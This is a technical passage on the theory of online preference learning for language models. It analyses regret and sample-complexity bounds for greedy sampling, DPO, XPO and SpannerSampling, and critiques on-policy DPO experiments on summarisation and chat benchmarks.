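The eluder dimension measures how often a new pair can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For two candidate rewards, let g be the difference between the reward gaps they assign to a pair. The uncertainty of a new pair is

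$$U_t(y,\tilde y) = \max_{r_1,r_2}\frac{|g(y,\tilde y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}g(y_i,\tilde y_i)^2}},$$

with λ a positive constant. It is large when two candidates nearly agree on every past pair but disagree on this one. The eluder dimension $d_{\text{elu}}$ is the largest possible value of $\sum_t\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over all sequences of T pairs. For rewards linear in d features, it is of order d up to logarithms, since each surprise uses up some of the d directions in which candidates can differ.

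In Xie and colleagues' two-response problem, the gap between the responses is ½ under one candidate reward and zero under the other. A pair that contains both responses adds at most ¼ to the sum when λ = 1, and a thousand such pairs add about 5.7. A pair of identical responses adds nothing, however many such pairs the learner draws. The eluder dimension therefore measures how many informative pairs a learner needs, but not how many draws it takes to get them.

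### Where the coverage went

The theorem gives total regret of order $e^{1/\beta}\,d_{\text{elu}}\log(NT/\delta)$. No coverage assumption appears, because step 3 replaces the coverage coefficient with the largest value it could take. The appendix proof, however, ends with a larger factor than the theorem:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac4\beta\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;d_{\text{elu}}\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

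The exponent is 2/β because the proof compares two candidates with each other, and the theorem's $e^{1/\beta}$ does not follow from this line.

| β | Factor in the theorem, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Factor in the proof, $(4/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 13,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 53 billion |
| 0.05 | 485 million | $5\times10^{19}$ |

Even with the smaller factor, the bound's logarithmic growth helps only after a very long run. With β = 0.1, an eluder dimension of 10 and a logarithmic term of 20, the bound on total regret is about 4.4 million. Regret is at most 2 per round, so the bound is vacuous for the first two million rounds.

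Wu and colleagues also analyse preferences that no reward function can represent. Their theorem for this case again has the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, but the leading term in the proof contains $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about $10^{39}$ at β = 0.1.

This is compatible with the exponential lower bound for online DPO. While the current policy equals the reference policy, it doesn't matter which one supplies the second response, so greedy sampling takes just as long to produce its first informative pair. In the lower-bound problem, total regret reaches $e^{1/(8\beta)}/16$ with constant probability, or about 17,000 at β = 0.01. The problem has only two candidate rewards and a small eluder dimension, so the regret bound can hold only if its remaining factor is exponential in 1/β.

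Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary, and they acknowledge that optimistic methods do not have it. The two-response problem shows that greedy sampling cannot avoid an exponential factor, although an exponent of 1/(8β) would be enough for that example.

The factor can also be far larger than the problem's actual coverage ratio. At β = 0.05, the target in the two-response problem gives the better response about 12 times its reference probability, while $e^{1/\beta}$ is 485 million. The analysis assumes the worst reference policy and reward function in the permitted range, so a good starting model does not improve the guarantee.

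The proof also doesn't show any benefit from updating the sampler. The same paper's offline theorem requires about $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comparisons when both responses come from the reference policy. This bound has the same exponential as the online proof but no eluder dimension, so these bounds give no reason to collect comparisons during training rather than before it.

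Later work has improved the two factors separately. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension but keeps an exponential dependence on 1/β. In its comparison, greedy sampling does better than an optimistic bonus when the KL penalty is strong, and worse when the penalty is weak. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives greedy sampling a regret bound of order $d^4(\log T)^2/(\beta\,C_{\min})$, with no exponential factor, but $C_{\min}$ comes from assuming that the features are well covered.

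### Simulations with a strong penalty

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on a small artificial problem with six possible responses and prompts represented by five random numbers. For Bradley-Terry labels, they compared it with two optimistic versions with different bonus sizes. They ran each experiment five times. All the methods converged at about the same speed, but greedy sampling finished with slightly higher total regret.

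The main experiments used β = 1, and a further set used values down to 0.33. At β = 1 the penalty is so strong that the theorem's factor is only 2.7. According to the paper's description of the setup, the six rewards for a prompt typically span about 2, which is more than the theorem allows, but a span of 2 still limits the ratio to about 7. When the reference policy is off by at most that factor, little extra exploration is needed. The experiments therefore support the claim about the growth in T, but they don't test greedy sampling at the β values of 0.1 or below that are common in language-model training.

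### Paying for coverage once

The inequality in step 1 comes from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, who used it to confine the cost of coverage to a first batch of data. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Draw m pairs from the reference policy, fit a reward function, and compute the policy that is best for it.
2. Draw n more pairs from that policy, refit the reward on all m + n comparisons, and return the best policy for the new fit.

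The first batch has to be large enough to bring the reward error below β for every response, up to a constant for each prompt. The first fitted policy then gives each response at least $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, of its probability under the target. The second batch is therefore drawn from a policy with a known, moderate coverage coefficient, however bad the reference policy was.

The condition that makes this possible compares errors in reward instead of probabilities. $D^2$ is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate rewards r and r′, some shift b(x) gives

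$$\big(r'(x,y)-r(x,y)-b(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; D^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r'(x',y')-r(x',y')\big]$$

for every prompt and response. The shift is there because comparisons never reveal a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. If $D^2$ is 100, a disagreement that averages 0.01 in squared size over the reference policy's responses can be no larger than 1 on any single response.

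Up to constants, the two batches need

$$m \approx \frac{D^2\,e^{R_{\max}}\log(N/\delta)}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{e^{R_{\max}}\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where N now counts candidate rewards up to small differences. Coverage affects only m, and the target accuracy ε affects only n apart from its effect on N. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for β below ¼ and small ε, some problems require at least $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons from any algorithm, so the second batch can't shrink by much more than the factor $e^{R_{\max}}$.

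The same paper analyses the condition that Song and colleagues used, which is density-ratio coverage for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. Under this condition, the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε) instead of being added to it. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it could be additive here too.

The difference is large when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the good one of two responses has probability p = 0.001 under the reference policy, and the reward class allows any gap up to 1. The best shift is half the disagreement between two candidates, so $D^2$ is 1/(4p(1 − p)), or about 250. The density-ratio coefficient is 1,000. With β = 0.1, and without the logarithm and $e^{R_{\max}}$, the numbers of comparisons are:

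| Shortfall | Additive cost, using $D^2$ | Multiplicative cost, using density ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25,100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 26,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 35,000 | 10 million |

Neither condition implies the other. If rewards are linear in a few features, $D^2$ can be small even when the reference policy almost never generates some response, because other responses show how its features affect reward. For this class, $D^2$ is at most the largest uncertainty of an experimental design that samples from the reference policy. A G-optimal design would reduce that uncertainty to order d, but the learner usually cannot choose the reference policy.

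But $D^2$ also depends on how often each prompt occurs, which density ratios do not reflect. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has two equally likely responses, whose rewards are unrelated to those for other prompts. Density-ratio coverage for that prompt is at most 2, yet $D^2$ is at least 10,000, since the other prompts provide no information about its rewards. Having $D^2$ as an additive term is therefore of little help for a language model if every unusual prompt raises it in this way.

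In Xie and colleagues' problem, $D^2$ is about $\tfrac14e^{1/(8\beta)}$, so the first batch must be exponentially large in $1/\beta$, consistent with the lower bound. Like Kim and colleagues' result for on-policy DPO, the two-stage guarantee separates the samples needed to overcome poor coverage from those needed for precision, but still requires both.

### Ranking the best response first

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that these analyses set the learner too hard a task. KL-regularised regret reaches zero only when every probability in the policy is right. Many applications use a reward model only to pick one response, so Kang measures what that choice loses:

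$$\mathcal{G}(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y r(x,y) - r\big(x,\hat y(x)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat y(x) = \arg\max_y\hat r(x,y).$$

This is the temperature-zero regret, which is zero whenever the fitted reward ranks the best response first, even if all its other values are wrong.

The method is on-policy because the learner draws both responses from the current policy. For pairs, it is equivalent to online DPO over the matching policy class. Kang proves that the method's expected cumulative temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long training runs. When comparisons come from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

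The name can mislead, because the chosen response isn't always the one the policy is most likely to generate. Suppose there are two possible responses, the good one has reference probability 0.001, β is 0.2 and the reward gap is 1. The target policy generates the good response only 13% of the time, so decoding at temperature zero would return the bad one even though the good one has the higher reward. Using Kang's guarantee would require searching all possible responses for the one with the highest fitted reward.

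Besides realizability, the theorem requires the set of candidate rewards to be compact. This means that, for any tolerance, a finite number of the candidates can approximate all the others to within that tolerance on every response. Bounded linear rewards meet this condition, as do many neural networks with bounded weights. Rewards must also vary continuously with the response, which is always true for text.

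The margin condition is much stronger. It requires that, for every candidate reward and almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed amount $\Delta_{\min}$. Kang defends this by pointing out that people cannot reliably tell nearly equal responses apart. But in text, the best answer usually has an equally good paraphrase, which leaves no margin.

The condition applies to every candidate reward, not only the true one, so it also conflicts with the usual policy classes. Two candidates that differ by less than $\Delta_{\min}/2$ everywhere must have the same best response. If any candidate can be changed gradually into any other, as in a linear class with a ball of parameters, then all candidates share the same best response and there is nothing to learn. The linear softmax class violates the condition outright because it contains the zero reward, under which all responses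 tie. The theorem is therefore non-trivial only when gaps separate the candidates, as they do in a finite list.

### What the constant contains

The bound on total regret depends on a number $\gamma_0$. This is the smallest increase in average loss, over pairs from the reference policy, that results from replacing the true reward with a candidate that picks the wrong response. Kang proves that $\gamma_0$ is positive because a continuous, positive function on a compact set has a positive minimum, but the proof gives no value for it. The total regret is then at most about

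$$\Delta_{\max}\,\frac{1+\log(2N_\gamma)}{c}, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma_0^2\,e^{-8B/\beta}}{128\,(\log2+2B)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. $N_\gamma$ is the number of candidates needed to approximate the class closely, and B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average.

$\gamma_0$ depends on the reference policy's coverage. In the two-response example with p = 0.001, suppose there are only two candidate rewards, one that puts the good response ahead by 1 and one that puts it behind by 1. This class meets both conditions. The wrong candidate raises the average loss by 0.46 on informative pairs, but only one pair in 500 is informative, so $\gamma_0$ is about 0.0009. If p were ten times smaller, $\gamma_0$ would also be about ten times smaller, and the bound would be about a hundred times larger.

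At β = 0.1, the bound for this example is about $10^{44}$. Most of that is slack in the proof, but the true constant is also large. The first pair almost certainly contains the same response twice, which leaves both candidates fitting equally well. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way, its next policy gives the good response a probability of about 1 in 22 million. It then waits about 11 million rounds on average for an informative pair, and its top choice is wrong in every one of them. The total regret stops growing with T once that pair arrives, but it is at least of order 11 million.

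An offline learner does much better here, since about 20,000 comparisons from the reference policy are enough to rank the good response first with 99% probability. Wu and colleagues' version would also escape sooner, because it draws its second response from the reference policy, so about one pair in 1,000 would be informative.

A theorem in Kang's appendix shows this dependence for finite lists of preference models. The rate at which errors disappear contains $e^{-2/\beta}$ multiplied by a sum over pairs of responses, each weighted by the product of its two reference probabilities.

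Kang's simulations use Wu and colleagues' six-response problem, with β between 0.33 and 1. In 50 runs for each β, the temperature-zero regret fell nearly to zero well before round 100. In the offline setting, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a 1/n curve. Kang searched for a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.2, and accepted the 47th candidate. The reference policy chose uniformly among the six responses, so density-ratio coverage was at most 6 and the hidden constant could not become large.

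## Saving comparisons but not computation

Most of the guarantees so far bound the number of labels but not the number of responses generated. Foster and colleagues count the two separately. Labels are usually scarcer, since each may take a person's time or a slow run of a proof checker, while generating another response takes only computation. But a method that needs few labels may still have to generate an enormous number of responses to find the ones worth labelling.

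### The sampling oracles

The analysis uses the linear softmax class. It is simplest here to describe a policy by its reward weights, w = βθ in the earlier notation, so that

$$\pi_w(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(w^\top\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and the true reward is $w^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The learner knows which responses are possible, but not their features or how likely the reference policy is to write them. It gets this information from a sampling oracle, an idealised source of responses that comes in two strengths:

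- The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns a response from the reference policy, along with the response's features.
- The strong oracle takes a prompt and any weights w, and returns a response from $\pi_w$ along with its features.

Each call to the oracle is a draw. To get a label, the learner submits a response and receives a numerical reward for it.

Any language model can act as a weak oracle. The strong oracle is a bigger assumption because it samples from a reweighted distribution over complete responses, and there is usually no simple model that can sample from that distribution one token at a time. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds for learners with the strong oracle, while their algorithms need only the weak one.

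Online DPO labels every response it draws, so poor coverage raises both counts together. The question is whether a better method can lower both.

### A hidden response

Theorem 2.1 in the paper uses a problem with one prompt and Y possible responses. The reference policy generates an ordinary response almost every time, a hidden response with small probability q, and never any of the others. The hidden response has reward 1, and its feature vector is $w^*$, a random direction in d dimensions. All other responses have reward 0 and a feature vector of zero.

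The learner has three ways to look for the hidden response:

1. It can guess, by asking for the reward of a response it has never drawn. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/(Y − 1).
2. It can draw from the reference policy, which succeeds with probability q.
3. It can draw from a policy with other weights w. This multiplies the odds of the hidden response by $e^{w^\top w^*/\beta}$, which is a huge factor if w points close to $w^*$. But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The chance that $w^\top w^*$ exceeds β is at most $e^{-\beta^2d/2}$, and below β the factor is at most e.

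Until one of these succeeds, the learner sees only zeros, which tell it almost nothing about where to look next. The proof sets q to the larger of $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$ and 1/C, where C is the largest density-ratio coverage that the problem may have. To come within 1/4 of the target's KL-regularised reward with probability 3/4, the learner needs either at least Y/8 labels or a number of draws of order

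$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}.$$

For text, Y/8 labels is out of the question, so the learner has to make the draws.

With β = 0.1 and d = 1,000, both exponentials equal $e^5$, or about 148. If C is at least that large, the learner needs on the order of 148 draws, which any language model could produce in minutes. No other β gives a larger bound at this d, because changing β in either direction lowers one of the exponentials. The bound becomes large only when β is smaller and d is at least 1/β³. It is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, and about 72 billion at β = 0.02 and d = 125,000.

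The paper's introduction gives the cap as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, but the theorem proves the square root of that, $e^{R_{\max}/(2\beta)}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, these are about 22,000 and 148.

XPO's label count does not depend on the reference policy's coverage, and it draws only two responses per round. This is consistent with the theorem because optimising XPO's objective requires further draws, which those two do not include. XPO's bonus contains the log-probability of a response, which includes a normalising sum over all possible responses, whereas in the DPO loss that sum cancels. In the hidden-response problem, the bonus favours weights that take probability away from the ordinary response, and only weights that point towards $w^*$ do so. The learner cannot identify these weights until it has drawn the hidden response and seen its features.

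Exploration can therefore remove coverage from the number of labels, but not from the number of responses that the learner has to generate.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, accepts the computational cost and keeps the number of labels small. It measures a pair's uncertainty with the same formula as DEPO, $\sqrt{\psi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\psi}$, but builds the matrix Σ only from the pairs labelled in step 1 below. It works as follows:

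1. **Collect informative pairs.** For each of many prompts, draw pairs from the reference policy until one has uncertainty above a threshold ν, or until a fixed number of draws runs out. Ask for rewards only for a pair above the threshold, and add that pair to Σ.
2. **Estimate the reward.** Fit the weights to all the observed reward gaps by least squares.
3. **Truncate uncertain rewards.** Draw a comparison response from the reference policy. Score every other response by its estimated reward advantage over the comparison response, but set the score to zero if the pair's uncertainty is above ν.
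4. **Sample by rejection.** Draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. The accepted response then follows the policy that the scores define.
5. **Label and repeat.** Ask for the rewards of the accepted response and the comparison response, add them to the data and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

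In the first section's two-response example, only about one pair in 500 contains both the good and the bad response. Online DPO labels all 500 pairs. SpannerSampling discards duplicates without labelling them, because their feature difference is zero. A learner could save as many labels in this example by never labelling duplicates. The uncertainty test also excludes responses that are worded differently but would give the learner no new information about the reward.

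The learner labels at most about $d/\nu^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many it draws in step 1. As in the analysis of the enhancer, this is because each labelled pair reduces the remaining uncertainty. The algorithm sets $\nu$ to about $\beta/(R_{\max}\sqrt d)$, so it labels at most about $d^2R_{\max}^2/\beta^2$ pairs.

The same threshold explains the truncation. When a pair's uncertainty is below ν, the error in its estimated reward gap is at most β, which changes $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ by a factor of at most $e$. Without truncation, estimation error could give a very high score to a rare response with poorly understood features. The policy would then multiply that response's probability by a much larger factor than the target applies to any response, and rejection sampling would take correspondingly longer. With truncation, for most comparison responses, no response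 gets more than about $15\,C_{\text{ratio}}$ times its reference probability, where $C_{\text{ratio}}$ is the density-ratio coverage of the reference policy.

The collected pairs cover the feature differences that are common under the target, whereas an optimal design would cover every possible response. This narrower coverage is enough for the proof, and sampling cannot provide more with a reasonable amount of computation.

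### What the guarantee costs

Theorem 3.1 bounds the average shortfall of the algorithm's policies by ε. Ignoring logarithms, it requires

$$n_{\text{labels}} \approx \frac{d^2R_{\max}^2}{\beta\,\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}, \qquad n_{\text{draws}} \approx C_{\text{ratio}}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\;n_{\text{labels}}^2.$$

Coverage appears only in the number of draws. When ε is below β, the number of labels grows like 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for XPO. The improvement comes from the squared-error bound also used in the analysis of greedy sampling.

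With d = 10, $R_{\max}=1$ and β = ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 labels. If density-ratio coverage is 900, as in the two-response example, it gives nine trillion draws. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes ten times as many labels and a hundred times as many draws. The algorithm matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage, but the other factors in the number of draws are much larger than the bound requires. Foster and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reduce those factors.

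A single round also takes a lot of computation. The rejection sampler first estimates a normalising constant and then looks for a response to accept. With a coverage coefficient of 900 and 1,000 rounds, its settings allow up to 3.5 million draws for one accepted response. The settings also depend on the coverage coefficient, which nobody knows for a language model.

The learned policy still needs repeated sampling after training. It consists of the reference policy plus a rule for accepting responses, so each answer takes a number of draws proportional to coverage. Training an ordinary model to imitate the accepted responses would avoid these repeated draws. Foster and colleagues use imitation in one of their proofs, where it needs no further labels, but their bound on the running time grows with the number of possible responses, so the result doesn't show that imitation is practical for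 text.

A sequence of easier tasks could reduce the computation. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses SpannerSampling on tasks of increasing difficulty, using the target policy for each task as the reference policy for the next. The computation for each run then depends on the coverage between neighbouring tasks rather than across the whole sequence. If the original reference policy had a coverage coefficient of about a million, and twenty tasks divided it into equal factors of two, the twenty coefficients would add up to 40. This requires finding tasks that form such a sequence, and a single step with a large coefficient would bring back most of the computation.

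### Why a better loss is not enough

SpannerSampling is awkward to run, but Theorem 4.1 gives evidence that an ordinary training loop cannot, in general, achieve the same result, even with a better-designed loss.

The theorem covers proper algorithms, which ask for labels only on fresh draws from policies in the linear softmax class. Online DPO and XPO are both proper, as is any method that minimises some loss over the class and labels whatever the resulting policy writes. The theorem shows that no proper algorithm can meet both of these conditions on every problem in the class:

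- The number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- The number of draws and the running time are polynomial in d, $e^{1/\beta}$, 1/ε and 1/δ.

SpannerSampling meets both when $R_{\max}=1$. The time limit is generous, because density-ratio coverage is then itself at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Online DPO is compatible with the theorem because it can compensate for poor coverage by using extra labels.

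The result depends on the randomised exponential time hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of n short logical conditions. The conjecture is that even randomised algorithms need time exponential in n to solve 3-SAT.

The proof hides a related puzzle, Max-k-DNF, inside the features. The puzzle has d true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which demands particular values for up to k of them. The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and even a rough approximation is hard. In the learning problem:

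- Each clause becomes a response, and there is one extra null response whose features are all zero.
- The weights w represent an assignment of values to the variables, and $w^*$ is the best assignment.
- The reference policy gives all the clause responses together a probability of only $e^{-1/\beta}$.
- A policy multiplies a clause response's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$ if its assignment satisfies the clause, and by much less otherwise.

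These factors cancel, so a policy whose assignment satisfies 1% of the clauses generates a clause response about 1% of the time. If its assignment satisfies almost none, it nearly always generates the null response, whose reward of zero gives no information about $w^*$. A proper learner therefore has to find a fairly good assignment before its labels can help with the search.

To turn this into a proof, Foster and colleagues simulate the learner and answer every request for a reward with zero. If the learner never explores with a policy that often writes clause responses, the simulation is probably accurate and the final policy contains a good assignment. Otherwise, one of the exploratory policies contains a fairly good one. Either way, a fast proper learner that needs few labels would give a fast approximation algorithm for the puzzle, which the hypothesis rules out. The argument works only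 when the number of labels is small, because the guaranteed quality of the assignment falls as that number grows.

SpannerSampling avoids the problem because it can draw about $e^{1/\beta}$ responses from the reference policy, discard the null responses, and label only the clause responses. A proper learner may draw the same responses and observe their features, but it can't choose which ones to label.

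The theorem settles a question that Xie and colleagues raised about XPO. Under the hypothesis, no implementation of XPO for the linear softmax class can both keep its label guarantee and always run in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't show that XPO is slow on typical problems. It also doesn't apply to developers who generate several responses and send only some of them for labelling, because selecting responses makes their method improper.

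### Exploring one token at a time

Density-ratio coverage compounds over the length of a response, but Foster and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes pay for the worst single token instead. For a response with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_H$, token-level coverage is

$$C_{\text{token}} = \max_{h,\,x,\,a_1,\dots,a_h}\frac{\pi^*(a_h\,|\,x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\,|\,x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})}.$$

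In the first section's example, where the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, token-level coverage is 1.1 instead of nearly 14,000. If the ratio is 2 at each token, token-level coverage is 2 instead of about $10^{30}$.

The algorithm for this setting, MTSS, learns the last position first and works backwards. At each position it keeps a collection of informative beginnings of responses. It completes each beginning twice, once with the token it is studying and once with a fixed alternative, and uses the difference in KL-regularised reward to estimate the value of that token. It then searches for beginnings where its estimates are still uncertain, adds them to the collection and repeats. A language model can easily restart from a chosen beginning because it only has to read the text so far.

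Theorem 5.1 bounds the number of labels by a polynomial in the feature dimension, the response length, the size of the weights and 1/ε. The bound on the number of draws is polynomial in these and in token-level coverage. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because the exponents are much worse than those for SpannerSampling. The bounds do not depend on vocabulary size, so each "token" could be a longer unit, such as one lemma in a proof.

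The theorem also assumes that the target's next-token probabilities at every position come from a linear softmax policy. A reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues give an example with two tokens, each either 1 or 2, and a uniform reference policy. The features at the first position are the same whether the token is 1 or 2, and the features at the second position distinguish only the sequence (2, 1) from the rest. With a large enough reward for that sequence, the target produces it 99% of the time. But a next-token policy that is linear in these features must choose 1 or 2 with equal probability at the first position, so it can't produce (2, 1) more than half the time.

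The features at each position therefore have to indicate which tokens lead to good endings, even though the reward arrives only at the end. Next-token probabilities alone are not enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves lower bounds that grow exponentially with response length for samplers that can draw the next token after any beginning. Such bounds hold even when the sampler also has an approximate reward model for unfinished responses.

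Token-level coverage can also be larger than coverage of complete responses. Suppose the reference policy starts with A or B equally often. Every response that starts with A has reward 1, while one that starts with B has reward 1 only if a particular second token follows, which has probability 1 in 1,000 under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, coverage of complete responses is about 2, because good responses are common. But after B, the target policy makes the rewarded second token about 960 times as likely as the reference policy does. Token-level coverage includes this ratio because it takes the maximum over all beginnings, even those that a good policy could avoid.

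### Knowing the features in advance

The two-round design method has no coverage term in its guarantee and doesn't need a long search through samples. This is compatible with Theorem 2.1 because the method starts with the features of every response. In the hidden-response problem, only the hidden response has nonzero features, so a learner given all the features can identify it without any samples or labels.

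Kim and colleagues include Foster and colleagues' work among methods that remove the dependence on coverage. This is true of the number of labels SpannerSampling needs, but the number of samples it draws still grows in proportion to coverage. Kim and colleagues' method avoids both dependences only by assuming access to information that Foster and colleagues' learner has to obtain by sampling.

### From rewards to comparisons

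All these results use numerical rewards, which describe a proof checker's feedback better than a person's choice between two answers. The lower bounds also hold for comparisons, which can't make either problem easier. The constructions behind these bounds give exact rewards, so a learner could generate the Bradley-Terry label for two responses by tossing a coin weighted according to their rewards.

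To use SpannerSampling with comparisons, Foster and colleagues replace the least-squares fit with a logistic loss like the one in DPO. The number of labels in this version does not depend on coverage, but it gains a factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$, which is exponential in the reward range. Lopsided comparisons cause this factor, as they do in earlier bounds.

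## Experiments with language models

Language models meet few of the assumptions behind these guarantees, but experiments can test whether fresh on-policy comparisons help in practice. Kim and colleagues ran two sets of experiments alongside their theorem.

### Five rounds of summarisation

The first task was to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that already had supervised training on summaries. In each of five rounds, the model wrote two summaries of every post and then trained on these new pairs with the DPO loss at β = 0.1. The preference labels came from the scores of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The off-policy baseline trained for five passes (epochs) over the pairs from the first round.

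Kim and colleagues ran on-policy and off-policy DPO five times each and used GPT-5 mini to compare the resulting summaries with the starting model's. On-policy DPO made large gains in win rate and reward, while off-policy DPO levelled off early and declined after its first epoch.

The first round's pairs come from the starting model, so the baseline is a fair example of the fixed sampler in the theory. But the on-policy version receives five times as many labels. The lower bound for offline learning implies that the extra labels alone can shrink the error by a factor of about 2.2, with no change in coverage. Several passes over the same pairs also encourage overfitting, which fresh pairs avoid regardless of which policy generated them.

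A fairer baseline would draw five fresh pairs per post from the starting model, label them all and train for the same number of steps. The experiments section includes no run with the same number of labels and no measurement of coverage. The results therefore support collecting new comparisons during training, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from better coverage or more data.

### Three rounds of general chat

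The second set of experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using β = 0.05 for DPO and labels from another reward model. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a GPT-4 model judges each answer against a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The length control adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

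Kim and colleagues also tested three methods that learn from the reward model's scores instead of binary labels. These are the on-policy results, in percent:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.97 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 31.97 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 31.97 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
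| REBEL with calibrated rewards | 31.97 | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

Off-policy DPO reached 41.26 after three epochs, only 1.4 points more than on-policy DPO achieved in one round. Two further on-policy rounds added 5.6 points. The same confound applies, because the setup implies that the off-policy run reused one set of comparisons. With roughly 60,000 prompts in the dataset, the off-policy run would have used about 60,000 labels and the three on-policy rounds about 180,000.

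The gains from on-policy DPO shrink from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. This pattern could fit an error that falls exponentially or at many slower rates. Three win rates are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and a win rate does not measure the distance between two policies.

The theory also predicts faster learning from exact scores than from noisy binary labels, but DPO outperformed every distillation method. This is weak evidence against the prediction because the methods used different settings. The labels also may not have been noisy. If the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred, the labels were deterministic, which requires infinite reward gaps under the Bradley-Terry model.

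Kim and colleagues describe the gains as "stable, monotonic" in the preprint's abstract but only as "stable" in the ICML abstract. On AlpacaEval, DPO and the distillation methods other than REBEL improved every round. Results on other benchmarks were less regular. For example, calibrated REBEL's score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, peaked at 76.40 in the second round and ended at 75.77.

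### Why REBEL declined

REBEL's win rate fell by 0.9 points between its third and fifth rounds. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL's moving reference lets the shift towards high-scoring responses compound until the policy collapses.

The decline is small for a benchmark of this size. A win rate near 43% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, although using the same instructions for every model makes the estimated differences between models more precise. The chat results also don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

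The explanation does not fit the settings well either. The experiment used β = 0.000001 in the first round, 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 in the remaining three. With exact fits, each round would add the reward multiplied by 1/β, so the reward's total multiplier would be 1,010,100 after three rounds and 1,010,300 after five. Nearly all the collapse would happen in the first round, and the last two rounds would change almost nothing.

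Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and does not come close to an exact fit. The model trained with REBEL may still have drifted too far because nothing kept it close to the starting model. Measuring the KL divergence from the starting model after each round would test this.

The calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that the policy already reflects, which should stop the compounding. In theory the strength of this correction equals β, but the experiment fixed it at 0.0003. With that value, an exact update would leave only one policy unchanged, the target for β = 0.0003, which can still be extremely concentrated. After five rounds this version scored 0.26 points above REBEL's best result, which is only slight support for the correction.

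### HyPO and distance from the starting model

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested HyPO, which adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses to offline DPO. Both methods use the same labelled comparisons, so this experiment avoids the difference in label counts. On TL;DR summarisation, with one epoch of training and three random seeds, GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each model:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
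|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model, as intended, and win rates improved. Based on variation between seeds alone, the improvement is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. In a separate run of five epochs, HyPO also limited the growing divergence that Song and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

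These KL values imply lower bounds on coverage, because KL divergence is an average log-ratio and the largest log-ratio is at least the average. For the larger DPO model, some response is therefore at least about $e^{69}$, or $10^{30}$, times as likely as it was under the starting model. All-policy coverage is at least this large if the policy class contains the trained model. The summaries have at most 53 tokens, so the geometric mean of that response's per-token probability ratios is at least 3.7.

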